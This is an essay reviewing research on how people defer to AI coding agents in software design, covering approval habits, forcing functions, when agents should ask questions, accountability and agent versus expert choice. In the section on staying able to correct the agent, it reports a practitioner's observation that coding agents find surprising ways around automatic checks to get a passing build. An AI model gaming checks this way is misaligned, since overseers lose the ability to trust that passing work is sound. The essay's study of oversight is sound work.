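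Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. Compared with people working alone, those in the first experiment were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports accuracy of roughly 31% with the faulty chatbot, which implies about 46% for people working alone and 71% with the accurate chatbot. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.

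Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, in which people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own. They distinguish it from offloading, which is handing over a limited task on purpose, as with a calculator. In a second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In a third experiment, people received money for right answers and feedback after each answer. These conditions changed performance, but a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, while those who enjoy effortful thinking or scored higher on fluid intelligence were less likely to.

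The results clearly show that the advice influenced people, but not that following it was foolish. With a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15, consulting the chatbot helps on average when it is right more than 15/40 = 37.5% of the time, and people have good reason to expect better than that from a modern chatbot. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether someone copied an answer or read the explanation and found it convincing. The third experiment is the most worrying because feedback gave participants a chance to learn that this particular chatbot made mistakes.

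The puzzles probably test human judgement under easier conditions than design decisions do, because a person can check a short puzzle's answer in a minute. An architect who suspects that a key-value store will be hard to maintain may need to run it for months to find out.

### Advice from several AIs

An architect who doubts one agent can ask two more. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, March 2026) reports how people respond to advice from one, three or five AIs. In the first of its two studies, 260 people each made 50 predictions on one of three topics: someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. For each prediction, they answered, read each AI's prediction and explanation, and answered again. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, and people were right about 64% of the time before seeing advice.

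Three advisers led to more accurate answers than one on the income task (about 74% against 71%) and the dating task (68% against 64%). They made no detectable difference on reoffending, and five advisers were no better than three. What mattered more was whether the advisers agreed. The table shows results for panels of three, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the majority's:

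| Task | Kept a right answer against a unanimous panel | Kept it against a split panel | Gave up a wrong answer for a unanimous panel | Gave it up for a split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more willing to stand by a correct answer, but also less willing to correct a mistake.

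It is reasonable, up to a point, to follow a unanimous panel more often than a split one. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right about 93% of the time when all three agree, but the majority is right only 70% of the time when they split. But the AIs in this study were decision trees trained on the same data, and language models also share many errors, as Kohli found with nine judges. An architect who asks three agents about a database and gets the same answer from all of them may therefore treat it as much stronger evidence than it is. Some participants also described social pressure, writing that they felt they had to go along with the majority.

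Reading advice from five AIs helped least when they split three to two, with no detectable improvement in any of the three tasks. In the second study, presenting the AIs in a more human-like way did not increase conformity on average.

### Automatic approval and interruption

Experiments show what people do in an hour with an unfamiliar tool, but Anthropic has records of how habits change over months. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

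Together, the two figures suggest that many people move from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in, though the first figure alone would suggest growing deference. This change has a drawback for design decisions. A developer who interrupts when the agent is already writing tables for a key-value store has to judge the choice quickly, and each finished file makes it harder to reverse.

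We can't tell from approval records who chose the design. A user may spend the morning on the plan and then approve every action automatically, or approve each command by hand without ever having read the plan. People who dislike working with agents also stop using them, so experienced users differ from new ones partly because of who stayed, not only because they have had more practice.

### When people turn the machine down

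People can also defer too little. McIntosh and colleagues, in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer* (2021), compared radiotherapy plans made by a machine-learning system with those made by human planners. Physicians chose between the two without knowing which was which, first for 50 past patients and then for 50 patients who would receive the chosen treatment. They judged the machine's plan acceptable about as often in both phases, 92% of the time in the first and 86% in the second. But they preferred it in 83% of cases in the first phase and only 61% in the second, when their choice determined the treatment.

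The fall from 83% to 61% may have occurred because physicians looked more carefully when a patient's treatment depended on the choice, as the effort model predicts for a larger penalty. Distrust of machines when something is at stake is an unlikely explanation, because the comparison was blind and physicians could not reject a plan for coming from a machine unless they recognised its style. Nobody established which plan in each pair was better for the patient, so the fall could reflect under-reliance in the second phase, insufficient care in the first, or a difference between the patients.

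Whatever the cause, the result is a reason for caution about all the experiments above. Participants in most of them had a few pence or nothing at stake, so people who deferred there may judge more carefully when they have to run the system. But people may also defer more at work, since an experiment lasts an hour and a working architect may be reviewing the thirtieth plan of the week.

### Routine approval and cognitive debt

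Approval becomes routine when someone keeps giving it because earlier requests were fine. This is more likely when the agent is reliable. Suppose one plan in 100 has a serious flaw, and an architect who spends 20 minutes reading each plan carefully catches every flaw. The architect then spends about 33 hours reading for each flaw found. If half as many plans are flawed, that time doubles, and the architect gets less practice at recognising flaws.

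Direct evidence of routine approval is hard to get because reviewers who read carefully will also approve most plans if the plans are good. Developers told Wu and colleagues that they gave some approvals without close review, but these were for single actions, not whole plans. A stronger test would record how long people spend on a plan, or how they respond to one with a known flaw. Layton and colleagues did the latter with a single case.

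The consequences may build up as cognitive debt, which worried the focus group at EuroPLoP. Cognitive debt is the widening gap between what a system does and what its team knows, and Richardson (2026), in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, attributes it to agents writing code faster than people can read it. If the agent makes ten design decisions a week and the team comes to understand only six of them, after half a year there will be 104 decisions the team can't explain.

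Richardson argues that teams can choose how fast to let the agent work, and that the right speed varies within one system. People need to understand code that is central to a business, or that is tightly connected and hard to test, but they usually don't need to understand a standard connection to an email provider. On this view, some cognitive debt is harmless. The four developers need to know why the service uses a queue, even if they don't know how the email library retries a connection.

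Richardson writes from experience as a software architect and offers no measurements. Osmani's post *Cognitive Surrender* (2026) offers none either. It applies Shaw and Nave's idea to software engineers and says that most of them slip from offloading into surrender without noticing. The survey by Wu and colleagues lends this some support, since it reports worries about poorly understood code, but those worries are not measurements of lost knowledge. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which repeated deference to AI eroded what physicians could do unaided. That research concerns a general skill, whereas cognitive debt concerns knowledge of one system, and a team could lose either without the other.

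If cognitive debt does build up, the effort model predicts that it will reinforce deference. In the earlier example, the architect was right 85% of the time and the agent 80%, and the effort of judging a plan was equivalent to 10 points of accuracy. After a year of approving plans unread, the architect would know the system less well. If their accuracy had fallen to 70% and the effort of judging a plan had risen to 30 points, they would accept an agent with an accuracy as low as 40%. At the start, a large enough penalty for errors would have made it worthwhile for the architect to judge the plan themselves. Now no penalty would, because the agent, still at 80%, is more accurate than the architect.

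## Procedures that make people judge for themselves, and how well they work

A team that approves plans too readily can change the order of work, what the agent shows or what an approval requires. Seven procedures do this, and they address different causes of deference:

| Procedure | Cause it addresses | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a sketch before the plan | Anchoring on the agent's design | Meal choices |
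| Options without a recommendation | Accepting the top suggestion | Word puzzles |
| Cognitive forcing | Saving effort | Meal choices, psychiatric risk, plans for writing tasks |
| Evidence for and against each option | One-sided explanations | Word puzzles and other short decisions |
| A critic instead of a proposer | Anchoring | Blood-bank diagnosis |
| Reasons that a person must write | Approving unread | Novice programming |
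| Automatic checks of constraints | Overload | Architecture documents at one company |

Only the last two rows involve software, and neither of those studies measured whether anyone chose a better design.

### Criteria and a sketch first

In the first procedure, the architect writes down what matters and roughly how they would build the system before opening the agent's plan. For the notification service, this might take 20 minutes. The architect could write "recovery within 15 minutes, only components that at least one of us has run before, at most €200 a month" and sketch a relational database behind a queue. The criteria then come from the team, and the sketch serves as a second proposal.

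It may also help if the person and the agent work on separate designs at first. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people run a simulated control task under various divisions of labour with a computer. Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either worked alone. An architect who drafts a design line by line with an agent is working in a similar way, and could avoid this by sketching a design first. The comparison is loose, because the operators had to react to a changing situation, whereas an architect can take a day.

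They also found that when the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and understood the situation better, and performance improved slightly. But that task had an optimal option, whereas the shop still has to decide how much a minute of recovery is worth.

Architects can also anchor on their own sketch. According to *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), designers can become too attached to their initial ideas, and an AI's suggestions helped some of them look further. One participant said the AI found surprising combinations within a range they had already explored, and that these sometimes gave the best results. Some of the pilots who sketched in Layton and colleagues' experiment also missed a better route. The sketch is therefore more useful as an alternative to compare with the agent's plan than as a replacement for it.

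### Making people decide or wait

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance of an AI's advice, usually by holding the advice back. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

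Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row follows from the other two, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing |
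|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. It apparently also lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the advice was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. If these differences stayed the same for other AIs, forcing would raise overall accuracy only with an AI that is right less than about 79% of the time (19 × (1 − *a*) > 5*a*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy). With a more accurate agent, a team would need another reason to use forcing, such as that following a bad plan does far more harm than rejecting a good one.

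The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so answering first, the form closest to sketching first, was not clearly better than waiting. Participants found the forcing versions more complex, but no more mentally demanding. Participants who performed better also tended to like and trust the system less, which is a problem for a toolmaker who relies on user ratings.

Later results are mixed. A review by Raees and Papangelis lists cognitive forcing among the few interventions that positively influenced reliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three cognitive forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

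*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested two procedures in a diabetes meal-planning task. In one, the AI asked people questions about its suggestions, and in the other, people entered their own confidence. Neither detectably improved accuracy, but with 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the trial most relevant to generated plans, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group had to do both, and a fourth neither.

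People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who asked "what if" accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. The result also depends on the analysis. After adjustment for the task and participants' traits, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the plans accurately than the group without questions (odds ratio 0.45).

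The group sizes are another reason for caution. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to groups in rotation, yet 60 finished without questions and only 45 finished with the assumption questions. If the groups started out equal, at least a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more patient readers.

In separate interviews, all 12 participants thought one of the two kinds of question supported critical thinking better than no questions did. A team that adopts such questions because reviewers find them helpful is therefore relying on weak evidence.

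Making people work through every decision themselves also wastes time on the easy ones. A six-minute exercise for each of 40 decisions a week takes four hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues against requiring the same step for every decision. It also warns that adding such a step without extending the deadline may leave less time to think about the decisions with the most serious consequences. The bonuses in Holstein and colleagues' experiment likewise helped only when they were selective.

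### Options and evidence without a recommendation

An agent can also show the architect several designs without recommending one. Current tools such as Spec Kit and Kiro usually produce a single design. A developer can ask for three plans in random order with no recommendation, but the agent still chooses which three to show.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed going further with what he calls evaluative AI. Koon (2025) writes in *A Beautiful Mind* that the usual system "recommends and defends", whereas an evaluative one gives evidence for and against whatever options the person is considering and explains the trade-offs. If the architect is considering a key-value store, the agent would report that the store recovers in 6 minutes and that nobody on the team has run one. It would do the same for the relational database and let the architect draw the conclusion.

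In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared giving people evidence with giving them recommendations or explanations alone. People given evidence were more accurate and relied less on wrong advice than those given recommendations, but they also rejected slightly more good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that people given evidence took no longer to decide.

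A newer study by Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a smaller benefit. In it, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI's advice, generated in advance by GPT-4, was right 70% of the time. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got a plain recommendation, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

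What changed was how much evidence people needed before saying yes. Two architects can be equally accurate and still differ in this. Suppose each reviews 100 sound designs and 100 unsound ones:

| | Sound designs accepted | Unsound designs accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict architect | 60 | 10 | 150 of 200 |
| Lenient architect | 90 | 40 | 150 of 200 |

Signal detection theory measures this strictness with *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of sound designs accepted, *F* is the share of unsound ones accepted, and *Z* converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. The strict architect has a *c* of about 0.51 and the lenient one −0.51. In the experiment, recommendations made people more lenient than people working without AI, while evidence without a recommendation did not detectably change their standard. People who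 were better at the puzzles shifted as much as everyone else.

Whether leniency is bad depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If an unsound database takes weeks to replace and rejecting a sound one wastes an afternoon, the team should want the strict architect. The lenient one will do better if nearly all of the agent's plans are sound. The experiment used yes-or-no questions, and showing several designs side by side might affect people differently.

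Miller's method works as intended only if the evidence covers both sides. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 explain how each fact about a person might have led an AI to its prediction of their income or of whether they would reoffend. They instructed GPT-4 to support the prediction, so it argued only one side. These explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions, whether shown one at a time or all together.

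Accuracy rose and over-reliance fell when an algorithm selected which explanations to show, based on how earlier participants had reacted. But the algorithm needed past cases with known right answers, which a team choosing a database doesn't have. An agent that selects evidence for its expected effect on the architect would also have considerable control over the decision.

### A critic instead of a proposer

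In the fifth procedure, the architect makes the design and the machine looks for faults in it. The machine doesn't propose a design, so the architect has none to anchor on. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested the idea in 1999 with blood-bank technologists, who work out which antibodies a patient's blood contains. The technologists did the analysis on screen, and the system displayed a warning when a step looked wrong. Technologists who worked with the warning system misdiagnosed fewer cases than those who worked without it.

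An agent's mistakes also do less damage when it criticises a design than when it proposes one. If it proposes a design with a fault it can't recognise, the architect starts from a faulty design. If it criticises the architect's design and misses the same fault, the architect is no worse off than without the agent, unless they take the lack of warnings as approval.

The procedure has two drawbacks. The architect has to design the system first, which gives up much of the speed that made the agent attractive. False alarms can also outnumber correct warnings. If 10 of 100 design choices are faulty, and the critic flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, it produces 8 correct warnings and 9 false ones. An architect who learns that most warnings are wrong may start dismissing them all. Kakran and colleagues' agents would have the same problem, because they mixed trivial risks with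 critical ones.

For software, a reasonable compromise is for the architect to sketch the choices that are hard to reverse, one agent to criticise the sketch, and another agent to design the rest. Nobody has yet compared this with the usual procedure, in which an agent writes a plan and a person approves it.

### Reasons in a person's own words

A decision record can force some thought if a person has to write the reasons. *Architecture Decision Record*, an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, suggests that writing the record may be worth more than the document itself, because it clarifies people's thinking and brings out disagreements that the group then has to discuss. In the shop's team, the developer on call and the person paying the bills might not notice that they want different designs until someone tries to write down why the team chose one.

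*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) reports the closest test, in which one group of novice programmers had to explain the AI's code before they could apply it. At first, 72% of them called the step annoying or an obstacle. But among those who later fixed a hidden bug, 64% said it was the only reason they knew where to look. One participant wrote that they had been about to click "Apply" when they realised they didn't know why the code worked.

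Another participant gave a circular explanation, was allowed to continue, and failed to fix the bug. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes the same danger among experienced reviewers, who may learn to enter meaningless text to get past a required field. Requiring people to write reasons therefore doesn't ensure that they think about the design.

Agents make this easier, because they can fill in the box themselves. A practitioner's post, *Coding agents love decision records*, also reports that when agents maintain the records, each clarification becomes an amendment that explains why it was added, small details turn into rules, and the prose gets hard for people to read. The post's remedy is to put explicit instructions about decision records in the agent's instruction file. A team could also let the agent write the context and the consequences but have a person write the reason,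 in two or three sentences.

### Automatic checks and the Agentic Software Architecture Workflow

A person who has to check 30 facts about a plan has less attention left for the choice. Some constraints need no judgement, so a program can check them. For the notification service, it could check the deployment settings to reject any server outside the EU, add up the monthly prices, and time a test notification. The architect would then see only designs that pass and could concentrate on recovery, maintenance and cost.

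The Agentic Software Architecture Workflow combines such checks with decision records and compulsory approval. Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, developed it at a large industrial software company, where about 15 architects and senior developers did design work. It works as follows:

1. The architect puts the requirements and other background documents for a feature into a folder.
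2. The agent reads that folder, diagrams of the existing system, a template, and a catalogue that gives every component an identifier.
3. It drafts an architecture document. Where information is missing, it must insert a visible "to do" marker instead of plausible filler. For each design decision, it must name at least one alternative and the reason for rejecting it.
4. An automatic check blocks component identifiers that don't match the catalogue and looks for unfinished sections.
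5. The responsible architect and a chief architect or system owner review the draft and sign it.

The agent suggests one design, and the human can accept, revise or reject it. Klatt and colleagues place this at about level 4 on a ten-point automation scale and keep the human decision as a last chance to catch errors.

In an evaluation of the workflow, the agent recreated 13 existing documents from their original inputs. The median score rose from 67 to 89 on a 100-point scale. Scores also became much more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 19.2 points across 19 older documents to 3.8 across the 13 new ones. But the scores came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family that wrote most of the documents, and the new documents were labeled as agent-generated. The new versions also had better templates and richer background material, so the agent accounts for only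 part of the improvement.

These scores measure how complete, consistent and traceable a document is, and a document can be all three while describing a poor design. People had also already designed the features that the agent was documenting. Its drafts got full marks for stating reasons and alternatives in 12 of 13 cases, which confirms that a thorough decision record is no longer evidence that a person thought about the decision.

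Klatt and colleagues had 13 practitioners each generate and review a document in about half an hour, then interviewed them. Eleven said they would not accept an agent's document that no human had reviewed. Yet nine accepted the draft largely as it stood, some because time was short or they didn't know the feature. Nine of the 13 found or suspected an error, and one draft described the wrong component. The four who noticed nothing didn't know the feature and didn't have enough time to review the draft.

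Automatic checks did not necessarily free people to think about the design. One practitioner, who had previously reviewed whether a solution would work in production, now checked whether the arrows in the diagrams were correct. Another estimated that reading, understanding and correcting a draft would take at least a day. A third, who said "I just clicked and asked the question," felt no ownership of the result.

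A company that adopts the workflow therefore has to use some of the drafting time it saves to have people who know the system review the documents. Klatt and colleagues recommend focusing that review on the parts where the agent had to infer something its sources didn't state. They also warn that reviewers may be tempted to skip the review when the documents look polished.

### When an agent should ask

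All these procedures begin once a person knows there is a decision to make. If an agent would otherwise make the choice by default, the agent has to raise the question first, and each question takes some of the developer's time.

Suppose the agent is unsure how the shop will search old messages. If its guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess would take ten hours to fix, the expected rework is 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours. Asking a question that takes six minutes to answer therefore saves time on average, and would do so even if the chance of a wrong guess were only a little over 1%. But if the agent is unsure how to word a log message that anyone can change in a minute, the same 20% chance means an average of 12 seconds of rework, so it should guess.

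The calculation assumes that the developer knows the answer. If the developer is right 90% of the time, asking still leaves an expected loss of one hour, so it saves 54 minutes after subtracting the time spent on the question. If the developer is right only 80% of the time, the same rate as the agent, asking saves nothing. A developer who replies "whatever you think is best" has deferred again, though at least they now know about the decision.

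Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built agents that follow this principle by weighing the expected gain from a question against the burden on the user. In four tasks, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, these agents matched or beat the researchers' best hand-tuned rules.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents an interruption budget, which is a maximum number of questions, and adds a larger penalty for less useful questions. One such penalty is 1 − *v*/10, where *v* is the question's expected usefulness on a scale up to 10, so a question rated 8 adds 0.2 and one rated 2 adds 0.8. The paper also distinguishes what an agent can look up with its tools from what only the user knows, such as an unstated preference. An agent should find the server's location itself and ask about things like how much the team minds a phone call at 3 a.m.

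Timing matters because a wrong guess gets more expensive as the agent builds on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. The table shows the average chance of at least one success in three attempts:

| What was missing | Never supplied | Supplied after 10% of the work | After 90% | Known from the start |
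|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, in tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 39% | 80% |
| A data source or other input, in tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 25% | 57% |
| A constraint, in code repair | 56% | 81% | 68% | 81% |

Learning the goal after 10% of the work helped a great deal, but at 30%, success had already fallen to 50%. Learning about inputs late did more harm than good. Learning about a constraint was still useful near the end. Each row covers at most a few dozen combinations of task and model, so the exact figures are uncertain. Design choices that are hard to reverse probably resemble goals, since most of the later work depends on them.

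When the models decided for themselves whether and when to ask questions, they asked too late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude.

Those models were about a year old by late 2026. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test in 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 in 63%, and the weakest of the nine models in 39%. In a separate quiz about what the client wanted, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%.

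The 67% partly reflects strict scoring, because one failed test fails the whole task. With about five main requirements per task, an agent that had an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would complete about two-thirds of the tasks. Models that understood the client better also tended to deliver better software, but this may be because more capable models do both better.

SWE-Clar's instructions required agents to ask about important details, so its results show what agents can learn by asking, not how often they would ask unprompted. Agents were also free to choose the software's internal structure, so a model could get full marks by asking the client about every function and never mentioning the database.

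These tasks are based on conversations between real clients and freelancers. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, so early questions would catch most of them. Because the rest came up later, an agent also has reason to pause again before steps that are hard to undo.

### When the user prefers another design

Coding tools already have a natural place for such questions. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent reads the code and writes a plan, and changes nothing until the user approves. Pausing before building takes little time, but users can't tell which lines are design decisions just by approving the whole plan. The agent could list those decisions separately, with the alternative it rejected for each, and ask about the two or three that would be hardest to change.

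The developer may then disagree with the agent. AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave in such cases. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution lists standards that a conscientious professional would follow, including pointing out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the other person's final decision. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec similarly allowed a model to push back politely as long as it respected what the user decided.

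If the shop's developer insists on a key-value store, an agent that follows either document should therefore explain its objection and then build what the developer asked for. Zhu and colleagues' tests suggest that agents will usually comply. But this protects only developers who have formed a preference. If a developer has never thought about databases, an agent can respect every decision they make and still settle most of the design itself.

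## The arguments over who should choose

Almost everyone would let an agent name variables but wants a person to decide what a system is for. People disagree about the design decisions in between, such as which database the notification service should use. Some would leave these decisions to the human, some would leave them to the agent, and others would divide them according to how much depends on each decision.

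### Values and local knowledge

The case for having a human choose begins with the designs that remain after an agent has discarded the dominated ones. Choosing among them requires judging how much a minute of recovery is worth and knowing the people who will run the service. Participants in the focus group behind *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* argued that AI doesn't know a team's skills or a company's strategic goals.

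The obvious objection is that the team can tell the agent about its circumstances. It can write in the instruction file that its database specialist leaves in March and that nobody on the team has run a key-value store. It can also give the agent access to its calendar, incident reports and old decision records, and the agent may then know more about the company than the newest developer does. I think the objection is right as far as facts are concerned.

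Two things are harder to pass on to an agent. One is a fact whose relevance nobody has noticed. The team will mention the specialist's departure only if someone has connected it with the database, though an agent that asks good questions can help with this. The other is a preference that nobody has formed yet. In Müller and colleagues' study, a physician exceeded a dose limit after seeing what keeping to it would sacrifice, but would have told an agent beforehand to keep to it.

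But this premise shows only that the team has to be asked, perhaps several times and with real trade-offs on the screen. An agent could do all that and then pick the design itself, so supporters need another argument for why a person should make the final choice.

### Answering for the result

Accountability might explain why developers should choose the design. If they must answer for the service, it seems unfair to let an AI agent choose instead. It also seems unwise, because the developers could not prevent the failures they would have to explain.

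However, people do answer for things they did not choose. An employer pays for damage that an employee causes, and an insurer pays for accidents it did not cause. A software firm could pay for the failures of a database that an agent picked, and include the expected cost in its prices. These arrangements work because they only move money, so they don't help a developer who loses a job or a licence over the failure. The premise that responsibility requires choice is therefore much stronger for personal blame than for compensation.

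American engineering rules tie personal responsibility to control. Many public works need the seal of a licensed engineer, who must have been in "responsible charge" of the design. The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as active engagement from conception to completion. The engineer must personally make the engineering decisions or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing finished documents without taking part in the design does not meet this definition.

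The society's Board of Ethical Review applied the rule to AI in a 2024 opinion, Case 24-2. An environmental engineer had used AI-assisted drafting software to prepare plans for groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The Board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not consider using the software unethical in itself. The engineer had also used AI to draft a report and checked it thoroughly. The Board accepted this use of AI but objected to the engineer's uploading of confidential client information.

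Most software developers need no licence, so the rule doesn't apply to them. If it did, the usual way of working with coding agents would often break it. An architect who first sees a design when the agent submits the complete plan is reviewing a finished document, however carefully they read it. They would come much closer to responsible charge if they wrote the criteria, sketched a design and chose among alternatives.

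Naming a responsible person can also do harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. After an accident, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that a signal to close a valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve was closed. Another case is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but decided that the company was not criminally liable.

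An architect with ten minutes to approve a forty-page plan has formal authority over the design but no real authority. The company can still say that a human approved every design, and if one fails, it can blame the architect.

A company can respond to Elish's objection in two ways. It can give the accountable person enough time and influence to shape the design, or it can move the accountability to whoever does shape it, which may be the platform team or the agent's supplier. So the accountability premise supports human choice only if the company is willing to do the first; otherwise it supports moving the accountability.

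### Staying able to correct the agent

Another premise is that people who stop choosing will gradually lose the ability to notice and correct an agent's mistakes, and that someone will need that ability when the agent is wrong.

The evidence on lost knowledge is thin, as the earlier discussion of cognitive debt showed, but the focus group described a subtler version of the problem. One participant said that an architect who accepts a working solution without researching the topic misses part of the solution space. The architect still submits a proper design and can answer for it, but the design may be worse than one they would have found through research, and nobody notices because nothing breaks. Another participant regretted that junior developers now take their questions to an AI instead of asking senior colleagues and learning from their experience.

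One reply is that people can practise designing without an agent. A participant pointed out that aviation authorities make pilots fly without the autopilot for a certain amount of time, and a team could similarly design one small system a month on its own. This would preserve a general skill, but people wouldn't learn from it why an existing system was designed the way it was, such as why the notification service uses a queue.

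A second reply is that nobody needs to understand everything. One participant in the focus group thought people could still take responsibility for a component without knowing how it works inside, provided it was well contained and its properties could be measured from outside. This argument is persuasive for the program that connects to the email provider, but less so for design decisions, because many of those determine where the components begin and end.

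Finally, a programmer writing for the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) doubts that other agents could do the correcting. In the programmer's experience, agents make more mistakes in tangled code, leave code worse than they found it, and find surprising ways around automatic checks to get a passing build. The programmer argues that a system's design decays unless someone periodically reshapes it, and that it now decays faster because agents make changes faster. The programmer admits to having an interest in this conclusion, and notes that most companies have not yet seen an agent-built system reach its hundredth feature or second year, so experience can't yet settle the matter. A team could also tell an agent to do the reshaping, but I know of no long-term test of how well that works.

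Even if the premise is true, people only have to make enough design decisions to stay competent, plus the ones they would need to understand in an emergency.

### Whether the agent chooses better

The case for letting the agent choose is that it chooses at least as well as the human and that human approval adds delay without improving the result. The best recent evidence for the first claim comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor.

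Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time, typically reaching a comparable score with less than half as much. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The model's average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

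Choosing experiments resembles choosing designs in some ways. In both, someone has to pick from many options before anyone knows how they will turn out, and trying them all would be impractical. An architect deciding which two databases to prototype is literally choosing experiments.

The main difference is the score. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made their problems easy to verify, and models could check their progress on a validation set. No such score exists for the notification service, where cost, recovery and maintenance pull in different directions. In a variant of four of the problems, the researchers withheld the metric:

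| Efficiency compared with the best expert attempt | Metric known | Metric withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Efficiency roughly halved for both models, although with four problems neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, since the experts had known the metric. In almost every run the models built their own tests. Opus 4.5 made most of its tests from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly. An agent that has to pick a database without knowing what the team values must also invent a standard, and its choice may meet that standard very well without suiting the team.

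Mistakes do less damage in the experiments too. A researcher can cancel a bad experiment after an hour, but a bad database may stay in use for years, and someone has to get up at night to fix it. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which is closer to deciding what a design is for.

The strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An agent that rarely repeats its simulations might recommend one design over another because of a difference in recovery time that is only noise. The models' lack of originality matters less in design work. None of 540 submissions by models contained a component absent from the published literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, and most teams would be happy with a well-known database.

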